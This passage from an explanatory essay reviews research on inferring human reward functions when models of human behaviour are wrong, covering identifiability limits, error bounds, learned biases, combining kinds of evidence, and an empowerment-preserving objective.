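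Part of this sensitivity comes from the scale they use to measure error. Someone with β = 1 picks tea 50.25% of the time if it is worth 0.01 points more to her than coffee, and 49.75% of the time if it is worth 0.01 points less. A robot whose estimate of how often she picks tea is off by half a percentage point could therefore get her preference backwards. Because the scale leaves out the strength of a preference, this is the largest possible error on it, even though the wrong drink would leave her only 0.01 points worse off.

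The reward function for the lounge is also so strange that a robot that considered only a few sensible features of a task would never arrive at it. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible reward functions can remove some of the problems. For example, a wrong discount factor can be harmless if only one event earns a reward. But the remaining reward functions must include one that matches what the person wants, which is hard to ensure in a home.

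Their results about new environments may matter more in practice, because inferring a reward function is most useful when the robot has to act somewhere new. Even when a standard model of the human is correct, it doesn't guarantee that the inferred reward function will still give the right policy once actions have different results. If the cups in one kitchen never break, nothing a person does there shows how much she minds broken cups. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends the analysis to wider classes of human model, and also covers wrong models of the environment and transfer to new environments.

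### When a better model gives a better answer

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) are more optimistic in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, but they also prove that a nearly perfect human model can lead to a very wrong reward function. In their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and a hidden θ determines whether she prefers low or high numbers. The robot sees one choice. Suppose people with θ close to 0 are a billion times more likely than the Boltzmann model assumes to pick a number in a tiny interval around the one it saw. If the interval is narrow enough, the model still describes their choices almost perfectly overall. But the choice the robot saw is strong evidence that θ is close to 0, and the robot has no way of knowing this.

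Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the person's bias has to coincide with the particular actions in the robot's data. They then prove that such failures can't happen under two conditions. A single value of θ must fit the data best, and the probabilities must change with θ in a regular way, called *strong log-concavity*. For instance, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding must never lead her to prefer vanilla. Under these conditions:

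average of ‖θ′ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) · D

θ′ is the value the robot infers and θ* is the true value. D is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's real action probabilities and the model's, and c measures how sharply the fit worsens as θ moves away from its best value. Halving D halves the limit on the squared error, which lowers the limit on the error by about 30%.

The researchers also derived limits on D for particular biases, but the limits can be so loose that they rule out almost nothing. For example, if a person's γ is 0.98 and the robot assumes 0.99, with two actions and rewards no larger than 1 point, the formula allows D to be as high as 200.

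Their experimental results are more encouraging than this limit suggests. They simulated people with false beliefs about physics, short-sighted people and people who were still learning the task. In small mazes and in Lunar Lander, the inferred reward function was nearly right when the human model was nearly right. They then collected Lunar Lander flights from ten people, with the position of the landing pad as the hidden θ. These people tended to allow too little for gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways.

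The researchers trained a clone on all ten sets of flights to represent people, then gave the robot a human model that mixed the clone with a near-optimal pilot. As they increased the clone's share, the robot's estimate of the pad's position improved. They saw no sign that a small error in the model caused a huge error in the estimate.

This experiment tested only human models that improved in exactly the right direction. An engineer who corrects one bias but leaves another might not see the same steady improvement. The robot also had to infer just one number, from a range the researchers had chosen.

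Skalse and Abate object that two reward functions can be numerically close and still rank policies in opposite orders. They add that a single best-fitting reward function seldom exists in practice, and that Hong and colleagues do not establish how often strong log-concavity holds. These criticisms are fair, and Hong and colleagues acknowledge most of them. Their optimism still seems reasonable for a robot that has to infer one or two meaningful quantities, such as where somebody is trying to land. It is much less reassuring for a robot that has to work out everything a person cares about, because assuming a single best-fitting θ sets aside the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann described.

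### How much a known bias can reveal

A person's mistakes can reveal her goals if the robot knows her bias, as the example of the short-sighted driver showed. Chan and colleagues measured how much such mistakes reveal, using simulated drivers who each had one of four possible reward functions. The drivers planned three, five or seven steps ahead, and the robot knew how many.

| Steps the driver plans ahead | Uncertainty about her reward function that the robot removed | Match between a separate method's estimate and the truth (1 is perfect) |
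|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 0.999 |
| 5 | 41% | 0.940 |
| 7 | 0.3% | 0.350 |

Chan and colleagues proved that in some simple problems, optimal choices reveal nothing about a person's reward function, while Boltzmann choices identify it completely. They suggest that people might learn to act short-sightedly when demonstrating a task to a robot.

Modelling a person as short-sighted can help a robot infer her goals even if it assumes the wrong kind of short-sightedness. In one test, the simulated person looked a fixed number of steps ahead, but the robot assumed she discounted later rewards too heavily. It still inferred her reward function better than a robot that used the Boltzmann model. However, the robot must get even a rough description of a bias from a source other than the behaviour it is trying to explain.

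### Learning the bias from data

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (2019), Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to learn people's biases from demonstrations across similar tasks. Hong and colleagues report that Shah's team concluded that learning biases without prior knowledge is difficult. Chan and colleagues describe the method's improvement over the Boltzmann model as very limited, and say Shah's team blamed this on their neural network, which was less dependable than an exact planning method.

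The result is therefore hard to interpret. A better network might have learned more, but any network needs some assumption about how goals lead to actions. Armstrong and Mindermann call an anonymous 2019 submission with a similar aim a promising first attempt. Its planner starts noisily rational and then adapts to fit a biased person. That starting point is itself a normative assumption, because it favours explanations in which people mostly do what is good for them.

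Known goals give the robot a firmer starting point, as they did in Reddy and colleagues' simulated maze.

Suppose a man is using a joystick to steer a robot arm towards one of two cups, and 60% of his pushes point left. He may want the right-hand cup and misjudge the arm's drift, or he may want the left-hand cup and steer poorly. If the robot considers these explanations equally likely, watching him for longer won't help it decide between them, because both predict 60%. The robot could instead ask him to practise reaching for the right-hand cup. If he misjudges the drift, 60% of his pushes will still point left, but if he only steers poorly, 40% will.

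| Practice pushes | Pushes to the left | Belief that he misjudges the drift |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 20 | 12 | 83% |
| 50 | 30 | 98% |

Once the robot accounts for the drift, it can infer that he wanted the right-hand cup. This assumes that he tries to reach the cup he was asked to reach, and that he makes the same mistake when he chooses for himself. The inference would fail for someone who always did the opposite of what he wanted. But these assumptions are much easier to accept than assuming that he steers perfectly.

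### Corrections, comparisons and stated goals

Other evidence can help if it doesn't depend on a skill the person may lack. A person who pushes a robot arm away from a laptop is reacting to a movement in front of her, so the robot doesn't need to assume she could have planned the whole path. A man who can't steer the arm can still watch two recorded motions and say which he prefers. Comparisons can also include events that the robot would never see by watching him in his kitchen, such as a cup breaking.

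He could also just say which cup he wants, which may be enough if the goal is simple. People's statements about their broader values are less reliable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1983 study in which the order of the questions affected the answers, and Chan and colleagues warn that people's reports of their own goals may be biased.

Each kind of evidence therefore needs its own human model. Combining different kinds of evidence helps when their errors differ. A bad pilot isn't necessarily bad at describing what he wants, so a conflict between his words and his steering suggests that the robot has misunderstood one of them. Skalse and Abate recommend using other sources of data alongside inverse reinforcement learning, and suggest planning methods that allow for errors in the inferred reward function.

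### Helping without identifying the goal

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose that a robot shouldn't try to infer a person's actual goal, partly because goals change and behaviour may not identify them. It should instead keep many possible goals within her reach. For each possible goal g, the robot estimates C(g), the probability that she will achieve it, reduced for any delay. It then calculates her power to achieve goals in general:

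I = log₂ Σ C(g)²

If a woman can be sure of getting any of four drinks without delay, I is 2 bits. If the robot blocks the cupboard that holds two of them with its arm, I falls to 1 bit. If she has only a 50% chance of getting each of the four drinks, I is 0 bits, because squaring the probabilities gives more weight to options she can rely on. When several people are present, the full objective gives the most weight to those with the least power.

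A robot that keeps both cupboards clear is useful whether a person wants tea or coffee, so it has less need to guess correctly which one she wants. It still needs a model of human behaviour, because C(g) depends on how she would act if she had each goal. If the robot overestimates her ability to find the tea, it will treat her as having an option she doesn't have. Keeping the cupboards clear also helps someone who wants tea less than making it for her would. Heitzig and Potham's working hypothesis is that a robot can be both useful and safe without knowing anyone's actual goals, but their paper is theoretical and leaves the experiments to a companion paper.
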